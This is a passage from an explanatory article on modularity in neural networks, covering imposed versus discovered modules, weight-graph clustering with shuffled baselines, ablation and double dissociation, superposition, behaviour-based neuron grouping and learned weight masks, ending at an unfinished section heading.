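# Imposed and Discovered Modularity in Neural Networks

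## What a module is, and the two ways of getting one

A module is a part of a neural network that people treat as one unit with its own job. It may be a group of neurons, a set of weights, or a subspace, meaning a set of directions in a layer's output. Designers can fix the modules before or during training (imposed modularity), or researchers can look for them in a network trained without assigned modules (discovered modularity).

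A neuron in a neural network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. One popular function, the ReLU, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The activations of one layer form a vector with one dimension per neuron.

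A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and training repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, writes one step as Δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where w is a weight, E is the error (the loss) and η sets the size of the step. The formula doesn't refer to modules, so a weight changes if that lowers the loss, wherever it is in the network.

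Every example adjusts the same weights, so training on one changes how well the network handles others. Bullinaria shows this with a network that learns to turn spelling into sound. Partway through training, extra practice on "dint" improved its reading of "tint", extra practice on "pint" made it worse, and extra practice on "comb" hardly affected it.

People who want to understand or edit a network want modules because, if any weight can contribute to any ability, nobody can study one ability on its own or remove it without risking the rest. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that if a network can be split into independent pieces, a person can reason about it without holding all of it in mind. A clean module also gives an editor a definite set of weights to delete, and some assurance that deleting them won't damage other abilities.

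### Dense wiring and separate jobs

"Modular" covers two properties that need not go together. Structural modularity means that connections are strong within modules and weak between them. Functional specialisation is the degree to which different modules do different jobs.

Q, the usual score for how modular a network's wiring is, compares how tightly connections cluster inside modules with the clustering expected in a randomly wired network. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) give a formula for two equal modules that have every possible internal connection and a fraction p of the possible connections between them: Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)). Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when there are no connections between them.

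A module's job is harder to measure than its wiring. Béna and Goodman start from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules, in which a module does one part of a larger task, responds only to certain kinds of input, can break without disturbing other modules, and has restricted access to information outside itself. Each property needs its own test, and the wiring guarantees none of them. For example, if you split a network into two unconnected halves and trained both on the same pictures, its structure would be perfectly modular, but both halves could learn the same job.

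Béna and Goodman tested whether structure at least encourages specialisation. They built networks from two modules of 25 neurons and gave each module its own handwritten digit to recognise. In principle, the modules needed to share only one bit of information. Yet they specialised only weakly even at Q above 0.4, where at most about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exists, and specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum Q. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) also measures structure and specialisation separately, using one score computed from the weights and another from how differently each group's activity correlates with the network's two outputs.

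### Who sets the boundary, and who sets the role

A module's boundary determines which neurons, weights or directions belong to it, and its role is the job it does. People can fix each of these or leave it open, which gives four combinations.

| | People name the role | Training settles the role |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers fix the boundary** | A unit trained to mean "has wings" | An expert in a mixture-of-experts layer |
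| **Researchers find the boundary** | A subspace for syntax | A cluster of weights |

The "has wings" unit comes from concept bottleneck models, whose designers train particular units to match human labels on the training images. Experts are parallel sub-networks within a layer, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each input. The designers know which weights belong to each expert, but they usually don't choose what each expert does. They have to find that out by studying the trained network, as they would if it had no built-in parts.

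In weight clustering, researchers study the trained network to answer both questions. They treat the network as a graph and group its neurons so that strong connections fall mostly inside groups. They then still have to work out what each group does.

The syntax subspace is an unusual case because researchers choose its role in advance but find its location in the network. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) gathered sentences with the same grammatical template but different words, and paraphrases with the same meaning but different forms. They then trained a linear map on a language model's activations to place sentences with the same grammar close together in one block of its output, and sentences with the same meaning close together in another.

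The boundaries of a discovered module depend partly on the researcher's choices as well as on the network. Some methods for dividing graphs were developed for other problems, such as splitting work between processors. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) points out that applying them to neural networks causes problems because nobody knows in advance how many groups a network has or how large they are. Most researchers also ignore the direction of the connections to keep the mathematics manageable. Saha and colleagues had to choose how many dimensions each subspace gets and how far the map may distort the original space. Different choices can produce different modules from the same network.

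### Ablation, selectivity and double dissociation

The most direct way to find out what a module does is ablation, which means switching the module off, usually by setting its activations to zero, and seeing which abilities get worse. Suppose a network names both the colour and the shape of objects in pictures, and has two candidate modules, A and B. The invented figures below give the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when each module is ablated.

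| Module switched off | Colour task | Shape task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 35 |

Selectivity is how far ablating a module harms its own role and spares the others. Module A is highly selective for colour, since ablating it lowers the colour score by 40 points and the shape score by only 3. The whole table shows a double dissociation, because ablating A harms almost only colour and ablating B harms almost only shape. The first row alone would not be enough, since colour could just be the more fragile task, the one that any damage of that size would hit first. The second row counters that explanation, because ablating B harms shape much more than colour. If ablating B lowered the colour score by 25 points instead of 2, B would still matter for shape but would no longer be selective, because the colour task would partly depend on it too.

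Researchers often use a weaker test, checking only whether neurons respond more during one task than another. Saha and colleagues call this a proxy, since a neuron can be active during a task that the network would perform just as well without that neuron.

Double dissociation comes from neuropsychology, where the evidence is pairs of patients with opposite deficits, and psychologists have argued for decades over what it proves. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the classic objection that inferring separate functions from a double dissociation already assumes the brain is modular. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced a double dissociation in a network with no modules. Their network learned the past tenses of English verbs and, when intact, got every regular and irregular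 verb right. With 80% of its connections removed before training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular verbs right. In another run, they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending from the network 60% of the time, and it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular verbs right.

Neither intervention ablates part of a finished network, so the result does not carry over directly. In a closer case, two tasks use the same pool of neurons in different ways. Light damage may then hurt one task more and heavy damage the other, and Bullinaria warns against reading such a crossover as evidence of modules. He argues that many reported exceptions result from similar confounds. Even so, he obtained a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular words by damaging an undivided network globally.

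A researcher who works with artificial networks is partly protected, because she chooses what to ablate, can make the two ablations equal in size, and can compare each with the removal of a random set of neurons. The inference about hidden organisation also matters less for editing, where it is enough that deleting A removes one ability and leaves the other intact.

### Mutual information

When a network sends each input to one module or another, we can use mutual information, a measure that takes less compute and needs no ablation. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. To apply it to experts, *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) starts from a table of how often the router chose each expert for each class of input. Here is an invented example for 100 sentences.

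| | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Module 2 | 10 | 40 |

Dividing the counts by 100 gives probabilities. The mutual information is the sum, over the four cells, of p(m, c) × log₂ [p(m, c) / (p(m) p(c))], where m is the module and c is the class. Each module handles half of the sentences and each language makes up half of them, so p(m) p(c) is 0.25 in every cell. The two cells of 40 together add about 0.54 bits and the two cells of 10 subtract about 0.26, for a total of 0.28 bits.

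That value may look low, given that four out of five sentences go to the expected module. The maximum here is 1 bit, which would require all the French sentences to go to one module and all the German sentences to the other. Counts of 25 in every cell would give 0. *Mod-Squad* (2022) describes the same two extremes for experts and tasks. The value is zero when every expert serves all tasks equally often, and highest when each expert serves exactly one task.

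The score's maximum depends on the classes as well as the modules, so with eight modules and two equally common languages it still cannot exceed 1 bit. The score also measures only which inputs each module receives. One module might receive all the French even though another could process it just as well, and detecting this would require an ablation.

### Superposition, and what a neat boundary costs

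A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons instead of each having its own.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently of the other. One option is to store only the first feature and always read the second as off, which gives an expected squared error of p. The other option is to store the first feature minus the second. The result is positive when only the first is on and negative when only the second is on, so a ReLU applied to the number recovers the first feature and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. This fails only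 when both features are on, which happens with probability p². They then cancel to zero and are both read as off, each adding a squared error of 1, so the expected squared error is 2p².

Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and a much lower one when features are rare. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.05 for the dedicated scheme and 0.005 for the shared one.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learned such arrangements during training. The networks had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features were often on, only the two most important were represented, each in its own dimension. When each feature was off 80% of the time, four were represented, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, all five were represented, arranged as a pentagon.

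A boundary that reserves some dimensions for one role and the rest for another prevents the two roles from sharing dimensions, so the network must either lose features or become wider. Sharing works best between features that never occur together, because they never interfere with each other. Features that belong to separate tasks are often like this, so a boundary between tasks can prevent the sharing that works best.

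A neuron may also look mixed without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features on two separate neurons. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, and rotating them back recovers everything. Saha and colleagues look for modules in subspaces for the same reason, since two computations can be spread over every neuron and still be separable.

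Researchers disagree about how much superposition large language models contain. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata blames the best-known mixed neurons on flawed architectures and weak tools. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

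That last figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, held the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and tested 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, places the compression in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. If she is right, boundaries may be fairly easy to draw around neurons but not within the residual stream. Either way, a module usually contains many neurons, so finding that each neuron has one job would not show that neurons separate into groups with different roles.

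### What a fixed boundary leaves open

If designers fix a boundary and train the network on a loss that rewards only performance, what keeps a role from spreading across that boundary?

Gradient descent alone does not keep modules separate. If neurons in module A have spare capacity and can reduce the error on module B's task, the updates will use them for that task. The result is leakage, which is learning that ends up outside the part of the network assigned to it, or inside a part meant for something else. Preventing leakage takes something other than the reward for good answers, such as a connection too narrow to carry the second task, a router that keeps the second task's data away, a rule that blocks some of the weight updates, or an extra penalty in the loss. Any of these may reduce accuracy, and the size of the reduction will determine whether anyone would use it in a network that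 also has to perform well.

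## Finding modules in a trained network's weights

Ordinary training does not force a network to keep modules separate, but some may still form if dividing the work lowers the loss. The weights are the easiest place to look for them, since reading weights requires neither data nor running the network. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) built a test that uses only the weights to measure structural modularity, which they call clusterability. The test extends their group's earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020).

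### Cutting the network as a graph

The method first turns the network into a graph. In a fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. The edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has a weight equal to the absolute value of the network weight between them, so −3 counts as much as +3. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, each node is a channel (one filter's output), and the edge between two channels has a weight equal to the sum of the absolute network weights that link them.

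A good partition of this graph cuts through little weight. Filan and colleagues score partitions with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

X₁ to Xₖ are the k clusters. W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total weight of the edges between cluster i and everything outside it. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the total weight of the edges at each neuron, summed over all neurons in the cluster, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice, once for each end.

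If two modules have an internal weight of 9 each and a weight of 2 between them, each has a volume of 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If the internal weights are 5 each and the weight between the modules is 10, each volume is still 20, but the n-cut rises to 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.0.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives a number that is easier to interpret, the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads out of the cluster. This share is 10% when the cross weight is 2 and 50% when the cross weight is 10. Splitting an evenly wired graph into two random halves also gives roughly 50%.

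Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for all but small graphs, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called normalised spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of edge weights and D the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total edge weight. The algorithm computes the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), and takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per neuron, so every neuron gets k coordinates. If the network consisted of k disconnected pieces, all the neurons in a piece would have identical coordinates. When the pieces are weakly connected, neurons in the same piece still have similar coordinates. The k-means algorithm then groups the neurons into k clusters based on these coordinates.

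The researchers have to choose k, the number of clusters. They used 4 in 2020 and 12 in 2021, and reported similar results for 4, 7 and 10. With two clusters, none of 40 trained networks was clearly distinguishable from copies with the weights in each layer randomly rearranged. This is probably because splitting a layered network in two severs the least weight when the split separates early layers from late ones, and rearranging the weights within each layer doesn't change how much weight that split severs.

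### Shuffled weights as a baseline

An n-cut means little by itself, because the clustering algorithm can exploit any unevenness in the weights. A network with many zeros and a few large weights may be easy to cut even if its wiring is random. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffle the entries of each layer's weight matrix, which changes the weights' positions but not their values. They then cluster the shuffled network, compute its n-cut, and repeat the whole process many times.

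A network has high absolute clusterability if its n-cut is low, and high relative clusterability if its n-cut is low compared with those of its shuffled copies. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In MLPs trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights (L1 regularisation) lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 9.06, but the shuffled copies of the penalised networks averaged 6.50. The penalty had produced weights that would be easy to divide into clusters in almost any arrangement, but training had arranged them in a way that made this unusually hard.

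### Results on image classifiers

For the 2020 paper, the group trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They then pruned the networks, deleting small weights during further training until 90% of the weights were gone. They did this because pressure to save connections may be one cause of modularity in brains. They trained a second set with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. The table gives the number of networks, out of ten, with a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffled copies.

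| Training images | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 7 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles, in greyscale) | 1 | 9 |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies. Dropout reversed this, even though it might be expected to spread connections out, since any of a neuron's inputs may be dropped during training. Better performance can't explain the reversal, because the CIFAR-10 networks classified about 42% of test images correctly with or without dropout. The paper doesn't explain the effect.

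If a trained network has a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy, its modular structure is real, but it may still be slight. In the 2021 paper, pruned MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 8.88, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies. With dropout, the averages were 8.35 and 9.25. These gaps are about 10 and 23 times the standard deviation of the shuffled copies' n-cuts, but the trained networks' n-cuts are only 3% and 10% lower.

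That is why the 2020 paper called its networks "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. Even in its most clusterable set, Fashion-MNIST with dropout, 43% of an average cluster's connection weight led to other clusters, compared with 50% after shuffling. With the 12 clusters used in the 2021 paper, the figure for MNIST with dropout was 70%, compared with 77% after shuffling. Golechha and colleagues later described ordinarily trained networks similarly, as enmeshed. None of these networks comes close to the example with an n-cut of 0.2, though Filan and colleagues did get lower scores when they trained or initialised networks to be clusterable.

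Gradient descent might produce the slight structure whatever the data, or the structure might come from learning. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks failed to learn the labels, and after pruning none was more clusterable than all of its shuffles, even with 1,000 passes through the data. When the group cut the dataset to 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorised it, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffles. So the clusters seem to form as a network learns something, even something meaningless. Pruning alone doesn't explain them, because trained networks were also more clusterable than copies in which only the surviving weights were shuffled among themselves.

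### Tasks built to reward separate processing

The group suspected that clusters appear when parts of a network can compute different things independently. They tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each image contains two digits squeezed side by side. In one version, both digits are the same and the network names that digit. In the other, the digits are independent and the network gives the last digit of their sum, so it could help to read each half separately before combining the results.

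The sum task did produce more relative clusterability than the same-digit task. After pruning, its networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, and all five had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles. On the same-digit task the averages were 8.92 and 9.04, and only three of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. With clothing images, the two tasks differed little. The gap between trained and shuffled networks was 0.41 on the sum task and 0.35 on the same-item task, and the same-item networks had the lower n-cuts.

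If different regions of a network handled different kinds of input, training on a mixture of two datasets should give a lower n-cut than training on either one. Filan and colleagues tested this related prediction by mixing MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count, and it failed. Without dropout, the n-cut was 8.88 for digits alone and 7.36 for lines alone, and the mixtures fell in between, at 7.96 and 8.26. Although they caution that the line images are very artificial, the result counts against the intuitive idea that a network trained on two unrelated kinds of data will develop a separate region for each.

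Results for convolutional networks were less consistent. None of the small pruned networks trained on digits or clothing was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. On CIFAR-10, larger VGG networks passed this test reliably only when trained with both dropout and pruning. But six well-known classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, with n-cuts about 1% to 7% below the shuffled average. One of them, Inception-V3, had a very low n-cut of 2.91, but its designers had built it from parallel branches, and its shuffled copies scored 2.94.

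### Whether the clusters have jobs

Spectral clustering returns k groups from any network, so the groups need a separate test of function. The 2020 paper includes an initial test, which ablated parts of one Fashion-MNIST network, each part being one cluster's neurons in a single layer. A part counted as important if it held at least 5% of its layer's neurons, ablating it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and that reduction exceeded the reduction from ablating each of 100 random sets of the same size. Some parts met all three criteria, but many were too small or had little effect on accuracy. The paper gives, in its own words, "almost no understanding of the specific function" of the modules.

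In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested for two properties that a part of a network with its own subtask should have. It should be important, meaning the network performs worse without it, and coherent, meaning its neurons respond to related things. They compared each part with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

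Importance was the drop in accuracy after ablation. They measured coherence in several ways, including a class range and a visualisation score. The class range was how much more an ablation harmed the worst-affected image class than the least-affected one. For the visualisation score, they used gradient-based optimisation to construct an image that excites the whole part as strongly as possible, then recorded the strength of the response. A high score suggests that the neurons respond to related features.

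They then computed 2x / (x + μ) for each part, where x is the part's score and μ is the average score of its random sets, and averaged the results over each network. A value of 1 means the part scored the same as the average of its random sets, and 1.05 means it scored about 10% higher. These are the averages when they clustered the whole network by its weights.

| Network | Importance | Class range | Visualisation score |
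|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | not reported |

In three of the five networks, the typical part mattered less than a random set of neurons. But when Hod and colleagues ranked each part against its random sets, they found more highly important parts than chance would produce. Both results can be true if a clustering yields a few parts that matter a lot and many that hardly matter. Hod and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for finding groups of neurons that deserve a closer look.

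The class range comes closest to measuring selectivity, and every value in that column is below 1. Ablating a part usually spread the damage across classes more evenly than ablating random neurons did. This can't be only because parts that do little damage naturally have a narrow range, since the parts of VGG-16 did more damage than random neurons and still had a narrower range. So nobody could use these clusters to remove a network's ability to recognise dogs, for example. The clusters might still have other functions, such as detecting textures that many classes share. The visualisation scores give this some support, though in most of these networks the clusters based on weights had little or no advantage over random neurons.

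Redundancy could also explain coherent clusters. If several neurons are near-copies of each other, a clustering algorithm will probably group them, and the same image will activate them all. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy is not the main cause, partly because networks trained without dropout, which should contain fewer copies, often scored as well or better. But their appendix gives identical figures for those networks in the ablation and visualisation tests. This looks like a copying error, and it weakens their argument because at most one set of figures can be right.

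Their clearest example of a cluster with a specific function comes from the two-digit sum task. When they clustered the first layer of MLPs trained on it, almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, unlike random groups of neurons. But this is partly a result of the method. The input pixels are also nodes in the graph, so a first-layer neuron strongly connected to the left half will tend to join a cluster with those pixels.

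Casper, Hod and colleagues later combined the two lines of work in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, and described image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". That description is fair relative to shuffled weights and random neurons, but in absolute terms, most of the connection weight in the 12-cluster MLPs still crossed cluster boundaries.

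### Information missing from the graph

Taking the absolute values of the weights erases the difference between a neuron that excites another and one that suppresses it. The graph also omits the biases, which are constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs and that help determine when a neuron is active. A strong connection from a neuron that almost never fires counts as much as an equally strong one from a neuron that fires on every image.

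In a network with ReLU activations, different weights can compute the same function but produce different graphs. If you double all the weights into a neuron, along with its bias, and halve all the weights out of it, the network's outputs stay the same, but the edge weights change and the clusters may change too. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be clusterable, they corrected for this by rescaling each neuron's incoming weights to a standard size.

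Hod and colleagues tested how much it matters that a graph of weights leaves out neurons' activity. They built a second kind of graph, whose edges reflect the correlation between two neurons' activations. Neither kind was clearly better across all their tests. On the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, though, the activation-based clusters had visualisation scores roughly twice those of random neurons, while the weight-based clusters did no better than random or slightly worse.

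### Language models

Filan and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and nobody appears to have published the same test, with n-cuts and shuffled weights, on a current large language model. The method does not transfer directly to transformers, because no weights connect the neurons of one layer to those of the next. All signals between layers pass through the residual stream.

An alternative is to group neurons by their incoming weights. *MoEfication* (2021) treats each neuron's incoming weights as a vector and clusters neurons with similar vectors. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) applied this method to the language model Mistral 7B, splitting each layer's neurons into 128 clusters of equal size. It separately identified neurons that were unusually active on one kind of text, such as biology, code or legal documents. If the clusters corresponded to topics,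 each topic's neurons should be concentrated in a few clusters.

Pochinkov and colleagues describe the match between the weight clusters and the topic neurons as clear but incomplete. The topic neurons were more concentrated in these clusters in the trained model than in a randomly initialised copy, and more so in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. They did not ablate the weight clusters, so it remains open whether the model needs a given cluster for its topic. Some of the pattern predates training, since topics that shared many neurons in the trained model often shared them in the random copy.

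*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports modular structure in the trained weights of a language model that nobody had divided into modules. But the model has an unusual architecture, in which the weight matrices multiply out to a graph of direct connections between neurons. This makes the analysis much easier than in a transformer.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues' *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is the largest recent search for modules among a language model's neurons. Its graph links two neurons of Llama-3.1-8B if they repeatedly mattered for the same predictions, and doesn't use the weights between them. One of the groups it found consists of six neurons in six different layers that make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six usually changes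 the prediction a lot, so they seem to be redundant. Neurons that redundantly support the same prediction don't need strong connections to one another, so clustering the weights could easily put them in different modules.

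## Grouping neurons by what they respond to or cause

Neurons can serve the same function without being strongly connected, so some researchers group neurons by their behavior rather than their connections. They first have to decide what counts as similar behavior, because two neurons can respond to the same inputs but affect the output differently.

Suppose a digit classifier has three neurons. Neuron A responds to a 7 with a crossbar and raises the score for "7". Neuron B responds to a 7 without a crossbar and also raises that score. Neuron C responds to the crossbar, as A does, but lowers the score for "1". Grouping the neurons by their inputs puts A with C, while grouping them by their effects puts A with B.

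### Upstream and downstream similarity

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) use "upstream similarity" for how alike neurons' inputs are and "downstream similarity" for how alike their effects are. They measured both in 249 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST digits.

| Measure | Family | Two neurons count as similar if |
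|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations vary together across test images |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | changing the same pixels changes both of them |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | nudging either one moves the ten output scores in the same way |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | nudging one alters how much the other affects the loss |

They also computed a rescaled version of each measure so that a few highly variable neurons could not dominate, bringing the total to eight measures.

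Each measure gives a similarity for every pair of neurons in a layer, and these similarities can serve as the edges of a graph. Lange and colleagues then looked for the grouping with the highest modularity score Q, which Girvan and Newman developed for dividing networks into communities, and which Béna and Goodman apply to wiring. It can be written as

Q = Σ (w_c − a_c²)

with one term for each cluster c. Here w_c is the fraction of all similarity that lies between members of the cluster, and a_c is the fraction attached to its members when each pair's similarity is split equally between the two neurons. Squaring a_c gives the fraction we would expect inside the cluster by chance.

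Suppose four neurons have a similarity of 0.9 between neurons 1 and 2, 0.9 between neurons 3 and 4, and 0.1 for each of the other four pairs. The total is 2.2, and grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 keeps 1.8 of it, or 82%, inside clusters. Each cluster's neurons account for half of the total similarity, so the share expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%, and Q is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Putting all four neurons in one cluster keeps 100% inside, but the share expected by chance is also 100%, so Q is 0.

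Unlike spectral clustering, maximising Q also determines the number of clusters. Lange and colleagues used an approximate search, which rarely found more than six clusters per layer. They caution that Q's chance baseline comes from random graph theory and may not suit neurons related only by similar behaviour.

Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, dropout raised Q more than penalties on the weights did, especially for the upstream measures. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, probably so that one could supply the information when training switched another off. Redundancy can therefore raise Q without any further division of work. Lange and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable.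 The result also makes redundancy a more plausible explanation for the coherent clusters that Hod and colleagues found, at least in networks trained with dropout.

Lange and colleagues then compared the groupings that different measures produced for the same layer of the same network. Upstream measures mostly produced groupings similar to each other, and so did downstream measures, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. This difference also appeared in 500 untrained networks, where it was slightly larger, so training did not cause it.

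So describing a network's modules makes little sense without naming the measure that defines them. Grouping neurons by what they respond to can show where a network represents crossbars, but stopping it from answering "7" requires knowing the neurons' effects. The two groupings may disagree this much only in small digit classifiers, and Lange and colleagues doubt whether MNIST has a meaningful modular solution.

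This distinction also matters in language models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The inputs that activate the feature have no simple description, so a researcher who looked only at them would probably miss its role.

One way to combine the two views is to group by activity and then test the groups by ablation. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports groups of features for individual countries and for kinds of facts about them. Eight of the ten country groups begin in the first layer, while most groups for kinds of facts lie in the last quarter to half of the network.

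### Learned weight masks

Another approach is to choose a task and find which weights the network needs for it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, do this by training a mask, a set of on–off switches, one for each weight. They mask weights because two tasks can use the same neuron through different connections, in which case the neuron does little more than carry signals for both.

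The method first trains the network on the full task and freezes its weights. Each weight i then gets a trainable number lᵢ, which a sigmoid converts into the probability of keeping that weight, initially 0.9. At every step, the method samples a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities, multiplies the weights by the mask, and runs the network on examples of the subtask alone. Gradient descent adjusts the lᵢ to lower the subtask's loss plus a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, which favors removing every weight the subtask doesn't need. At the end, the method keeps the weights whose probability is above one half.

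The switches have to be fully on or off, because fractional values would let training build a new function by rescaling the weights. Since a hard switch has no useful gradient, the method uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. If the penalty strength α is too low, the mask keeps weights the subtask doesn't need, which can make two subtasks look more entangled than they are. Csordás and colleagues tune α on the full task, raising it until accuracy starts to fall and then lowering it slightly.

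They compare two masks by intersection over union, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. If masks of 100 and 400 weights share 80, this is 80/420, or 0.19. This ratio looks low even though most of the smaller mask lies inside the larger one, so they also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which gives 80/100, or 0.8.

However, nobody knows how much overlap to expect, so Csordás and colleagues rely more on deleting the weights that one subtask needs and testing the remaining network. In their view, a modular network should use different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights whenever it performs the same function (reuse).

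They tested specialisation with a network that either adds or multiplies two numbers, using the same input and output neurons for both operations. They tested reuse with a network that adds two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. All answers were modulo 100, and both feedforward networks scored 100% before any deletion.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
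|---|---|---|
| Those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Those for multiplication | 20% | 17% |

| Weights removed | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Those for pair 1 | 20% | 94% |
| Those for pair 2 | 92% | 21% |

Addition and multiplication were only partly separate. Their masks overlapped less in the middle layers than in the first and last, but multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and deleting multiplication's weights made the network fail at both operations. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps, deleting the weights for either operation left accuracy on both at 6% or below.

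The two additions, by contrast, show a strong double dissociation even though they are the same operation, because the network learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights. A double dissociation between two tasks therefore doesn't establish that they require different operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether the network shares weights depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on what it computes. They suspect that reuse is rare because the network would have to route both pairs of inputs to the same weights and then route each answer to the correct output, which is hard to learn with ordinary connections.

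Reuse was also rare in harder settings. In a series of tasks that differed only in how the pixels of MNIST images were scrambled, each new task shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier ones until the network began to run out of free weights, even though the network could have relearned its first layer and kept the rest. On SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", Csordás and colleagues trained networks on every kind of command and then trained masks on examples that included "jump" only by itself. The masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", which suggests that the networks had relied on weights for particular combinations rather than a general rule for "twice".

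Masks gave much more selective results on photographs than weight clusters. The researchers trained masks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving the output layer's mask alone. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a small convolutional network and by nearly 100% in a larger one, ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. Without the airplane weights, the small network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds.

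Part of this selectivity probably comes from the method. When a mask is trained on data without airplanes, any weight that pushes the network toward the answer "airplane" can only cause errors, so training favours removing it whether or not it belonged to a distinct airplane module. This may not matter to someone who only wants to delete an ability.

### Masks that create a function

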